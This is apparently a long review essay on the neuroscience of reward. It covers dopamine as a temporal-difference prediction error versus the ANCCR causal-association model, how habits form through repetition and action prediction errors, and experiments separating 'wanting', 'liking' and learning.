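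Campbell and colleagues also recorded from the striatal neurons that receive the dopamine. Neurons with D1 receptors responded more and more strongly to the first odour as training went on, while the responses of those with D2 receptors did not change. The extra activity lasted through the trial, and the D1 neurons did not react to the dopamine itself. V in the equation should behave the same way, since it predicts something to come.

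In the next experiment, Campbell and colleagues looked for the subtraction in untrained mice. They activated D1 neurons directly with seven patterns of light, some steady and some rising or falling. Dopamine rose when the activity began and fell when it stopped. During long, steady stimulation it settled below baseline, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. A temporal-difference error would do the same, whereas a simple rate of change would settle at zero. With no reward and a constant value V, the temporal-difference error is γV − V. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so with one-second steps a constant value of 1 gives an error of −0.47.

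In this account, the circuit passes the D1 signal to dopamine neurons twice, first as a quick excitation and then as a slower inhibition, which subtracts the recent signal from the current one. The balance between the two would set γ, which determines how steeply an animal discounts later rewards. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, so the quick excitation presumably occurs because some of those cells normally suppress dopamine neurons.

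Campbell and colleagues found a compatible result in mice working for real water. After the mice had learned that an odour predicted water, the researchers silenced the lateral accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to expected water grew sharply, but the response to unexpected water did not. Removing much of V from the equation would have the same effect.

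Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Uchida calls the arrangement a minimal loop. Dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to a cue, and the D1 neurons in turn drive dopamine through the subtraction. This is strong evidence for the mechanism claim, because dopamine alone, with no food or drink, changed how one kind of striatal neuron responded to the event that preceded the dopamine. The evidence about synapses is still indirect, since the experimenters recorded neurons' activity and inferred the strengthening.

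The learned effects were also small. The dopamine response to the odour and the dip were each about 5% as large as the response to unannounced water, perhaps because the light reached a small area on one side of the brain. The mice moved their faces more in anticipation after the first odour, but some showed the neural changes with no detectable change in movement. Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Mesa that the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed what the mice chose. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine.

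### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposes that dopamine instead signals causal associations. An animal meets countless sights and sounds, and tracking what each one predicts would take a lot of work. Rewards are rarer, so when one arrives, the animal could search its memory for what came before. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*.

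The model first learns how often a cue precedes a reward, and checks whether that is more often than chance. A clock that never stops ticking precedes every sweet, but it also precedes everything else. It then converts this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) · p(reward) / p(cue)

If the child heard a rattle before each of five sweets, p(cue | reward) is 1. If she heard twenty rattles altogether, rewards are a quarter as common as rattles, so the chance that a rattle leads to a sweet is 1 × 5/20, or 0.25. In ANCCR, dopamine signals that the current event has causes worth learning. A sweet is such an event from the start, and a rattle becomes one when the child learns that it leads to sweets.

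The two theories make the same predictions for most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the predictions differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds. According to the prediction-error theory, the first drop should cause the largest dopamine response. The error should then shrink as the mouse learns that drops keep coming and the value of waiting rises. Instead, the response grew in every mouse, as ANCCR predicts for an animal that starts with no record of sugar. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so a slowly acquired taste for sugar does not explain the growth.

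Another test used a sound that came 3 seconds before the sugar. Once the mice had learned this, the experimenters lengthened the delay to 9 seconds for good. The mice soon held back their licking, but the dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. Discounting should have reduced it. With the γ that Campbell and colleagues estimated, 0.53 per second, six extra seconds would cut the value of the sound to about 2% of what it had been. A different study of mice put γ near 0.9, which would still cut it by almost half. (Jeong and colleagues recorded in the core of the nucleus accumbens and Campbell's group in its lateral part, so the two figures for γ may not carry over exactly.)

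When the sugar stopped coming altogether, the mice stopped licking, but the sound still raised their dopamine long afterwards. In a task where one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar, the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the time of the second cue until the sugar arrived. The temporal-difference model they tested would have learned nothing under these conditions, but every mouse learned the task.

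The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* replies for the prediction-error side that Jeong and colleagues tested only relatively simple versions of temporal-difference learning. That method's predictions depend on what counts as a state, for instance whether an animal's wait between trials has a value of its own. Jeong and colleagues accept that some unknown choice of states might fit their data, but add that a theory that allows any choice of states cannot fail any test. Both complaints seem fair, and they suggest looking for results that depend on the subtraction itself, whatever the states are.

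The essay cites a 2020 experiment by its author's group. Mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. A jump forwards raises the predicted value at once, without any reward, so δ should be positive. Dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and fell after backward ones. According to The Transmitter, ANCCR does not produce this pattern. Jeong's group had claimed that it does, but the essay's author examined the signals their code generated and found they did not match the experiment.

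Dopamine also dips more when a reward is missing after a cue that signals it with 90% probability than after one that signals it with 10% probability. In temporal-difference learning, the corresponding errors are −0.9 and −0.1, ignoring discounting. ANCCR needs extra assumptions to produce the difference.

Another conditioning experiment supports the older theory. Licking and dopamine responses to a cue both decreased when the experimenters added unannounced rewards between trials, but stayed the same when a different cue announced the extra rewards. If animals judged the first cue by the share of rewards it preceded, both kinds of extra reward should have weakened the responses to it. A temporal-difference model that gives the waiting period a value explains both results. Unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the first cue signals a smaller increase in value. Announced rewards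 don't change the value of waiting, because the model assigns their value to the cue that announces them.

Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit found by Campbell and colleagues does not completely rule out ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the present value and the previous one. But the circuit makes it harder to argue that the brain cannot compute a temporal-difference error. It does not settle whether that computation governs learning with ordinary rewards, and the suppression experiment still counts against simpler versions of the temporal-difference account.

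### Rare rewards teach more

In the worked example, α was 0.5 on every trial, whether the next bell rang a minute or an hour later. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a study from Namboodiri's laboratory, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the time between rewards strongly affects how quickly learning happens.

Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received a drop of sugar water. The groups differed only in how long they waited for the next tone. A mouse counted as having learned once it reliably licked after hearing the tone but before the sugar came. The approximate training time is the average number of trials multiplied by the wait.

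| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards came 30 to 600 seconds apart, the mice needed about an hour and a half to learn, however many rewards they received in that time. Removing nine out of ten pairings of tone and reward didn't change how long they took. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials with one minute between rewards and 3.6 trials with ten minutes. Mice that learned to expect a shock showed the same scaling. The scaling broke down when the wait was an hour, at which exact proportionality would have required learning in 1.3 trials.

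Burke and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations for why mice that waited ten minutes between trials learned more from each one. These mice had only six trials a day, so each reward might have been fresher, or sleep might have contributed more to learning per trial. But mice given six trials a day one minute apart learned as slowly per trial as those given fifty. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not help either. Extra tones in the long gaps did not impair learning, and extra drinks of chocolate milk barely slowed it, so the rate of learning seems to depend mostly on how often the particular reward being learned about comes.

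In ANCCR, this scaling follows from how the model updates its estimates. It updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. Bayes' rule gives sensible answers only if both kinds of estimate cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come ten times less often, each one has to change the backward association ten times as much. Namboodiri told PsyPost that he had expected the first experiments to prove this prediction false (*Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*).

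In simulations, ordinary temporal-difference learning fit the data much worse than ANCCR, scoring 445.5 against 347.2 on a standard measure where lower is better. When Burke and colleagues made its learning rate grow with the time between rewards, it scored 352.7, which closed most of the gap. However, they had borrowed that adjustment from ANCCR, and the adjusted model still got the final size of the dopamine response wrong. The results are therefore better evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors.

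The simplest strengthening account also assumes a fixed learning rate. If each pairing of tone and sugar added a set amount to some synapse, mice with fifty pairings an hour would learn far more in the same time than mice with six. If the learning takes place at such synapses, η in the three-factor rule cannot be constant. Some mechanism must make each change about ten times larger when rewards come ten times less often, and a trace that fades within seconds cannot by itself measure a gap of ten minutes.

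### Errors about things that do not matter

Both theories tie dopamine to events that matter to the animal. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned about unrewarded sounds. In the first phase, cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. None of the four led to food, so r was 0 and every value should have been 0 too. The temporal-difference error for B is then 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, whether or not the rat expected B.

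At first all four cues raised dopamine by similar amounts, and the responses faded as the sounds became familiar. But the responses to B and D, which each followed another cue, faded faster and further than those to A and C. When Costa and colleagues reversed the order for five rats, the response to B returned immediately on the first trial in which no cue preceded it. For six other rats they kept the order but swapped the partners, so that A came before D. Dopamine rose again, but more slowly, over several seconds. The rats had apparently learned which sound followed which, and dopamine responded to the mismatch. Once food was introduced, dopamine at the same recording sites behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error.

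Costa and colleagues consider it unlikely that new sounds have a small value of their own because they might turn out to be useful, an explanation that would save the reward theory. If A and C worked like rewards, the responses to them should have grown with experience, as the response to B did when B later predicted food, but they declined. Costa and colleagues prefer to see dopamine as a general teaching signal for errors in prediction, including errors about reward. Some dopamine signals also seem to track errors about an animal's own actions.

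In the second phase, the rats learned that B led to food and D did not. In the third, Costa and colleagues played A and C again. Intact rats checked the food port more during A than during C, although food had never followed either. When the experimenters silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rats no longer showed this preference, but they still responded more to B than to D. Among the six intact rats, those whose dopamine responses to the announced cues had faded most in the first phase later showed the clearest preference. Six animals are too few to establish that the dopamine signal taught them the pairings. In these rats, dopamine in the final test was about equally high for A and C, which Costa and colleagues had not expected.

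### Ramps and immediate effects

When an animal runs towards a reward it knows well, dopamine in the striatum often climbs steadily along the way. Such a ramp is hard to explain by simple temporal-difference learning, because once the animal has learned the value of every point on the route there should be no errors left. A dual-process account from 2026 adds a second source of predictions. As well as the values it has stored from experience, the brain works out values from a mental map, using the distance to the goal. The error then becomes

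δ = r + γV_combined(s′) − V_stored(s)

where V_combined is a mixture of the two kinds of value. Early on, the stored values are close to 0. The mapped values are already high near the goal, so the error grows as the animal approaches it, and these errors train the stored values. The ramp fades as the stored values catch up, which matches recordings from mice over weeks of running between the ends of a track. It also explains why a reward at the goal can change the whole ramp on the next visit, even when the animal takes a different route.

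Supporters of ANCCR attribute ramps to timing. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that when mice ran down a virtual corridor for sugar water, ramps appeared if the pauses between runs were short but not if they were long. The paper proposes that an animal should keep past events in memory for longer when events are rare, and that ramps depend on this timescale. The dual-process simulations did not vary the pauses, so they do not explain this result.

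Dopamine may also affect an animal's immediate behaviour. Temporal-difference learning does not specify what makes an animal lick at a cue. Researchers usually assume that learned value does, and that dopamine therefore influences licking only by changing that value. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) used data analysis and modelling and concluded that dopamine also affects the response directly. If they are right, an animal that responds more while light activates its dopamine neurons may have learned nothing. Steinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their rats on the second cue without the light. The problem is more likely to affect experiments that treat licking as a measure of learned value, including many on both sides of the dispute over ANCCR.

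### What the mechanism claim needs

Temporal-difference learning and ANCCR differ mostly on when dopamine is released and how the brain computes the signal. Dopamine can strengthen a recently active synapse whether it signals a better-than-predicted outcome or a need to learn what caused an event. Campbell's findings on D1 neurons are consistent with both accounts, and the proposed synaptic mechanism remains consistent with the evidence so far.

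The theory that reward strengthens recently active synapses needs two amendments. In blocking, a reward that the animal fully expected can leave a recently active pathway largely unchanged, so whatever controls the synapse must take account of a prediction. It must also take account of time, because in Burke's mice the same reward has to change the brain by different amounts depending on how long ago the last one came. With both amendments, a defender of the theory can still say that learning consists of changes in connections.

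Costa's rats are harder to explain. When an intact rat hears A and checks the food port, no outcome has ever reinforced that action after that sound. The rat had learned that A goes with B and, later, that B goes with food, and at the test it seems to have put the two together. Connections between neurons presumably store both facts, but the one linking A to B formed without a good outcome, and no reward had strengthened a path from A to the food port. The rat resembles the child who goes to the drawer because she remembers where the sweets are. To cover this rat, the mechanism claim has to drop "a good outcome" as the cause of every useful change and add some way of combining stored facts when the animal acts.

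The equation for δ also takes the reward, r, as given. In a computer program, the designer sets r. In Campbell's main experiment, the strength of the light stood in for it. In the child, something has to turn the taste of a sweet into r, and produce a smaller r when she has already eaten ten. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton who admires the circuit study, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

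## How habits form, with and without reward

According to the habit claim, repeated reinforcement gradually turns an action an animal takes to reach a goal into one that the situation triggers. The action can look the same in both cases, so psychologists need a test in which a goal and a trigger lead to different behaviour.

### The outcome-devaluation test

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed such a test in the early 1980s. It has three steps.

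1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it has eaten some.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

Pressing the lever must deliver no pellets in the last step, because getting a sickening pellet after a press would teach the rat something new about pressing. Without pellets, the rat can hold back only by combining its knowledge that pressing leads to pellets with its knowledge that it no longer wants them. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less than rats that still want pellets, and a habit if it presses just as much. An equivalent test for the child would be to let her eat sweets at a party until she felt sick, and then see whether she still went to the drawer.

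In a 1982 experiment by Adams, some rats earned 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever and others earned 500. Adams then paired the pellets with nausea so that some rats in each group no longer wanted them. After the shorter training, these rats pressed less than rats that still wanted the pellets, but after the longer training they pressed about as much. The longer training seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

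This fits the habit claim, but the rats with longer training had also pressed the lever more often, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of 400 extra rewards from that of 400 extra presses. Other laboratories have also not always replicated the effect of longer training in rats, as *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports.

A rat may also keep pressing without having a habit, either because it has forgotten what the lever does or because it fails to connect that knowledge with its new dislike of the pellets. The same doubt affects psychiatric research. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do badly on versions of this test, and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, consider weak goal-directed control a more likely explanation than unusually strong habits.

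### Why habits are hard to produce in people

By 2018, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In that 2009 study, 31 people spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back.

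De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect and failed each time. Two of the attempts repeated the snack experiment. In another, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of a shock to one wrist. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. The students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected it.

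Two more research groups failed to replicate the 2009 result. Because most people in both the one-day and three-day groups had kept pressing for the unwanted snack, they suggested that a single day was enough to form the habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After either two or twelve blocks of training, the 107 participants learned that gold would now reduce their payment. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people cut back on pressing for gold. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. In the data from the two earlier groups, too, people were more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had done little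 to reduce its appeal, which makes it doubtful that one day of training had formed a habit.

People may form habits in these experiments but override them. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* asked participants to switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Those with extra practice showed a stronger bias towards the more practised set when they responded within about a second, but the difference had largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. This suggests that practice leaves a tendency to respond, which people can suppress if they have time to think.

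Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, while most experiments fit the practice into a few sessions. The paper also reports success in inducing habits with a new method.

### Stored values or repeated actions

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of habits that keeps reward at the centre. On this view, a habit relies on a cached value, a stored number for how much reward an action has tended to bring. In its simplest form, the value Q of pressing the lever changes after each press by

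Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. Once the rat has learned a high value, it can press without thinking of pellets. Feeling sick elsewhere doesn't change Q, because Q changes only when the rat presses and something follows or fails to follow. The rat therefore keeps pressing in the devaluation test.

Researchers call this kind of learning model-free. A model-based learner also learns which actions lead to which situations and rewards, so it can work out that pressing now leads to something unwanted (Kool et al., 2018). In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, the brain has both systems, and the less uncertain one takes control. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* explains that the model-based system is usually less uncertain early in training and the model-free system later. That would explain why longer training produces habits.

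Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that repetition alone is enough. In their theory, an animal's habits get stronger when it takes an action, whatever the action leads to. If H is the strength of the habit of taking a certain action in a certain situation, each choice in that situation changes it by

H ← H + α(a − H)

where a is 1 if the animal takes the action and 0 if it does something else. Let α be 0.1 and let H start at 0. The first press raises H to 0.1. The second raises it by a tenth of the remaining 0.9, to 0.19, and the third brings it to 0.27. After ten presses H is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, whether or not any reward came.

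The two formulas differ only in that the second replaces r, the reward, with a, the action. If each successful press earns a reward of 1, they give the same result until the rewards stop.

| Presses so far | Cached value, Q | Habit strength, H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rewarded | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 unrewarded | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 10 rewarded, then 10 unrewarded | 0.23 | 0.88 |

If a rat keeps pressing a lever that no longer delivers anything, the cached value of pressing falls but the habit strengthens. To weaken the habit, the rat has to do something else when it encounters the lever. Doing so ten times would lower the habit strength, H, from 0.65 to 0.23.

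Repetition alone cannot explain the rat's behaviour, because something has to make the rat start pressing and eventually give up. In the theory, a second, goal-directed system does both. It keeps the rat pressing while the rat wants the pellets, and the habit system learns from what the rat does.

The devaluation test cannot distinguish between the two theories, since neither Q nor H changes while the rat is away from the lever. But Miller and colleagues show that their model also explains several other findings, including that habitual behaviour is slow to change when an action no longer affects whether the reward comes, and that people and animals making the same kind of choice many times tend to repeat their earlier choices more than the rewards justify. The cached-value theory has more trouble explaining this repetition, because an action should not gain extra value without bringing extra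 reward.

To separate repetition from reward, an experiment must vary how often people do something without also varying what it is worth to them. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment. It is a Registered Report, which means that a journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers collected data. Responses that people had made more often during training became stronger habits in a later test. The strength of these habits was only weakly related to the usual value-based measures of habit.

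Results like this are good evidence that repetition matters. They show that a habit can form without reinforcement, but reward may still influence what people do. *The Law of Recency* makes the same point about its own findings.

### A dopamine signal for actions

The repetition theory also suggests a signal to look for in the brain. H can serve as a prediction of what the animal will do, so a − H is the error in that prediction. Researchers call it the action prediction error, by analogy with the reward prediction error. It is large when an animal does something it rarely does in that situation, and it shrinks with repetition. In the example above, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.35 after ten presses.

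In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a signal in mice. They studied the tail of the striatum, its rear part, which receives signals from the auditory cortex. A mouse began each trial by poking its nose into a central port, where it heard half a second of overlapping tones. It could then find a drop of water at a port on its left or right, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low.

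The table gives the main results. Cohen's d expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical variation in the measurements, and by convention 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Experiment | Mice | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail destroyed before training | 11, against 10 controls | Slower learning | 2.04 |
| | | Lower best performance | 1.70 |
| Dopamine fibres in the tail destroyed before training | 9, against 5 controls | Slower learning | 1.71 |
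| | | Lower best performance | 2.39 |
| Dopamine in the tail, first session against last | 9 | Smaller after training | 1.19 |
| Unfamiliar sound in place of a familiar one | 6 | More dopamine in the tail | 1.81 |
| Dopamine stimulated in the tail during the choice, weaker light | 10 | More choices of that side | 1.46 |
| The same, stronger light | 7 | More choices of that side | 2.07 |

The groups are small, and small groups tend to exaggerate effect sizes, so the exact figures are less reliable than their direction.

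Mice without a working tail of the striatum still improved, but more slowly, and they never became as good as the others. Infusing the tail during training with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to strengthen, also impaired learning. The drug did not affect mice that had already learned the task. Temporarily silencing the whole tail did make trained mice worse at the task, whereas silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not. These results suggest that the tail's synapses change during learning and that the mice then rely on them.

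Greenstreet and colleagues recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum and in the ventral (lower) striatum, where the signal resembled a reward prediction error. In the tail, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to the water, and the sounds alone had no significant effect. The rise became smaller over training, and changes in the mice's speed or angle of turning did not account for most of the decrease. The rise was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.

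The experimenters then replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise. The mice had to make the same turn as before but had no history of making it in this situation, so H for that turn would be close to 0 and the action prediction error close to 1. Dopamine in the tail rose more strongly, as the theory predicts, while the ventral striatum's response to the sound got smaller. Changing the amount of water, or leaving it out, had no significant effect on dopamine in the tail.

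This last result is slightly weaker than it looks. The experimenters excluded eight mice because dopamine at the recording site responded to reward, which other laboratories had not seen in the tail. They examined the brains of six and found that the recording fibres had missed the tail in all of them. That supports the decision to exclude the mice, but they did not examine the other two.

To test whether the signal drives learning, the experimenters used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as the mouse was choosing, on trials where the sound pointed to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice chose that opposite side more and more often. The light did not bias their choice on the trial when it came on, so it seems to have changed what they learned rather than moved them directly. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect. Stimulating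 either region when the mouse reached the side port and found out whether there was water also had no significant effect. Natural dopamine seemed to work the same way as the stimulation in the tail. In four mice, a larger response there made them more likely to repeat the choice on the next trial.

### How reward and repetition work together

A mouse that only repeated its past choices could not learn this task. At first it would go left and right about equally often after a high tone, so H for each side would stay around 0.5. Repetition alone would not lead it to prefer the side with water.

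Greenstreet and colleagues built a computer model with two controllers to show how reward could provide that preference. One controller learned from reward prediction errors and the other from action prediction errors, each through a three-factor rule with its prediction error as the third factor. The model chose the action with the highest combined score, plus some noise. The action-based controller alone never performed better than chance. The reward-based controller could learn the task alone, but the two learned it faster together. Once reward had made the model choose one side fairly consistently after a given sound, the action-based controller began to strengthen the same association.

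The action-based controller could also take over later. When the experimenters made the reward-based controller's connections for choosing actions fade once rewards had become predictable, the action-based controller gradually came to determine the choices. The fading was an assumption they added, but the mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it did once a mouse was right more than about 65% of the time.

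This arrangement makes habits stable. A few unlucky trials lower a cached value, but they don't weaken a habit as long as the animal keeps making the same choice. In monkeys, associations that depend on the corresponding region can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. The same stability means that a habit can persist after it stops being useful.

Greenstreet and colleagues never made the water unwanted, so they did not show that the mice's choices were habits by the devaluation test. They also confirmed, in some of the same mice, that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat and action signals, but they have not tested this.

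Even so, the claim about habits gives reward too large a role. Reward helps select which action an animal repeats, but repetition itself seems to account for much of the action's persistence. This explains better than reward alone why a habit continues after its outcome has lost its value.

This kind of strengthening is also a poor candidate for pleasure. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum comes when the mouse turns, before it knows whether there is any water. The signal is largest when the action is unexpected, even if the action turns out to be a mistake. When Greenstreet and colleagues let mice move freely in and out of a place where light stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the mice neither sought out the place nor avoided it. The stimulation could strengthen an association, but the mice showed no sign that they would work for it.

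Everyday habits also seem to involve little feeling. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that emotions are strong while an animal is acting for a goal and much weaker once the action has become a habit, because the situation then triggers the response without the brain having to evaluate the reward. This is compatible with the identity claim, because a well-practised habit is no longer getting much stronger. The early repetitions are harder for the claim to explain, because habits strengthen fastest then. If this strengthening were pleasure, typing a new password should be most enjoyable in the first few days.

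Someone who holds that pleasure is the strengthening of synapses could reply that only strengthening driven by reward counts as pleasure. Since synapses can also strengthen without the reward signal, the claim would then depend on that signal as well as on the strengthening.

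## Evidence that wanting, liking and learning come apart

Anyone who links pleasure to the signal behind reward-driven strengthening of synapses needs to find that signal in the brain, and in the late twentieth century many neuroscientists thought they had found it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, both then in Hebb's department at McGill, reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Olds soon called these places pleasure centres. He wrote in 1956 that a hungry rat would often ignore food and keep stimulating itself.

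The current clearly reinforced pressing, since the rats did more of it. Olds inferred that it also pleased them, because a person who keeps pressing a button usually enjoys what it does. Many of the effective sites lay along the dopamine fibres that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. In 1980 Roy Wise proposed that dopamine synapses turn sensations into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'". Under this hypothesis, an animal without dopamine would lose its capacity for pleasure.

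If Wise had been right, the identity claim would have had very strong support. Dopamine strengthens recently active synapses, so the same chemical would have produced both learning and pleasure.

### Second thoughts about the pleasure centres

Olds himself came to have doubts. In his final publication, in 1977, he wrote that nobody yet knew whether the sites had anything like pleasure in common.

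Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat, and a popular explanation was that the current made food taste better. Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in 1991 by watching rats' faces as they tasted sugar. During stimulation the rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their reactions to the sugar were no more positive. If anything, they were more negative, because the rats sometimes gaped and shook their heads as they do at bitter tastes.

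The current might still feel good in itself, and human patients can shed more light on this than rats. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes deep in the brains of psychiatric patients and gave some of them a button to press for current. One young man, known as B-19, had depression and a drug problem. Heath also hoped to change his sexual orientation, an aim that doctors now regard as unethical. B-19 pressed the button avidly, and Heath reported that he felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and a compulsion to masturbate in response to the current.

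Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, reexamine such cases and note that Heath never quoted B-19 saying that the current felt good. They suggest that the current made him want sex and more stimulation without giving him much pleasure. That could be right, but it sets aside Heath's own account because it lacks a quotation from B-19.

Modern patients provide better evidence because their doctors asked them what they felt. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues described depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The patients reported no pleasure from the current and usually couldn't tell whether it was on. But when it came on, one man remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited the cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime twelve years earlier. Because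 these patients were depressed, their brains may have responded differently from other people's. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure, and Kringelbach has seen stimulation elsewhere in the brain dramatically relieve chronic pain.

Wise himself gave up the hypothesis in the 1990s. He no longer believed that the pleasure a person feels is proportional to the amount of dopamine in the brain, and in 2008 he wrote that "pleasure is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations".

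### Measuring "liking" in a rat

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the hedonic reaction to an outcome. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that an outcome or a cue for it exerts on the animal. The quotation marks show that these two words refer to things an experimenter can measure, whether or not the animal feels anything.

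Experimenters measure "liking" with the taste reactivity test. They squirt a solution into a rat's mouth through a thin tube, film its face and count its reactions in slow motion. Sweet solutions make rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, and bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. The rat gets the solution whatever it does, so its willingness to work for food does not affect the result.

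Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and grimace at bitter ones on their first day of life. Berridge and Kringelbach add in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* that the speed of these reactions scales with body size by the same rule across species, which suggests that humans and rats inherited the reactions from a common ancestor.

The facial reactions seem to track how good a taste is for the animal at that moment, and are not a simple reflex to sugar. A rat that has eaten its fill reacts less positively to the same sweet solution than a hungry one, and a rat that has been sick after a sweet taste may gape when it tastes it again.

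These expressions do not establish whether the rat feels anything. The basic circuits for them are in the brainstem, although higher regions control them. Children born with almost no cortex still smile and giggle when a familiar adult plays with them. Some people take this as evidence that feeling needs very little cortex, but the expressions could also occur without feeling. Adults with intact brains can show hedonic reactions to images too brief for them to notice, without being able to report any pleasure. Reports are also an imperfect measure of feeling, since a person who has been through childbirth may rate the same pain differently from someone who has not.

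The test also works only for tastes. A rat does not make these facial expressions in response to an electric current or the company of another rat. Brain scans show considerable overlap between different human pleasures, but this is only a weak reason to generalise from taste.

### Changing one and not the others

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a poison to destroy rats' dopamine neurons, leaving about 1% of the normal amount of dopamine. These rats stop eating and starve unless fed through a tube, yet they reacted to a sweet taste in the mouth just as positively as healthy rats. This suggests that dopamine does not carry pleasure.

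The rats could also still learn about tastes. After a sweet taste had preceded nausea, they began to react to it with disgust. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine was responsible for "wanting" rewards, not for the pleasure of them or for learning about them. The conclusion about learning now looks too strong. Rats learn taste aversions unusually easily, and later experiments showed that dopamine can cause other kinds of learning, as when Steinberg and colleagues used light to undo blocking.

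If Wise's hypothesis is right, raising dopamine should also increase "liking". In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their neurons. The mice ran more eagerly down a runway towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no more "liking" when they tasted it.

Richard Palmiter's laboratory studied mice engineered to be unable to make dopamine. These mice barely move or eat, so the researchers keep them alive with daily doses of levodopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine. In 2003 Claire Cannon and Palmiter found that the mice preferred sweetened water to plain water even after the drug had worn off. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that such mice could also learn which arm of a maze held food. The researchers gave the mice caffeine to get them moving without restoring their dopamine. When the mice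 later received levodopa, their behavior showed that they had already learned where the food was.

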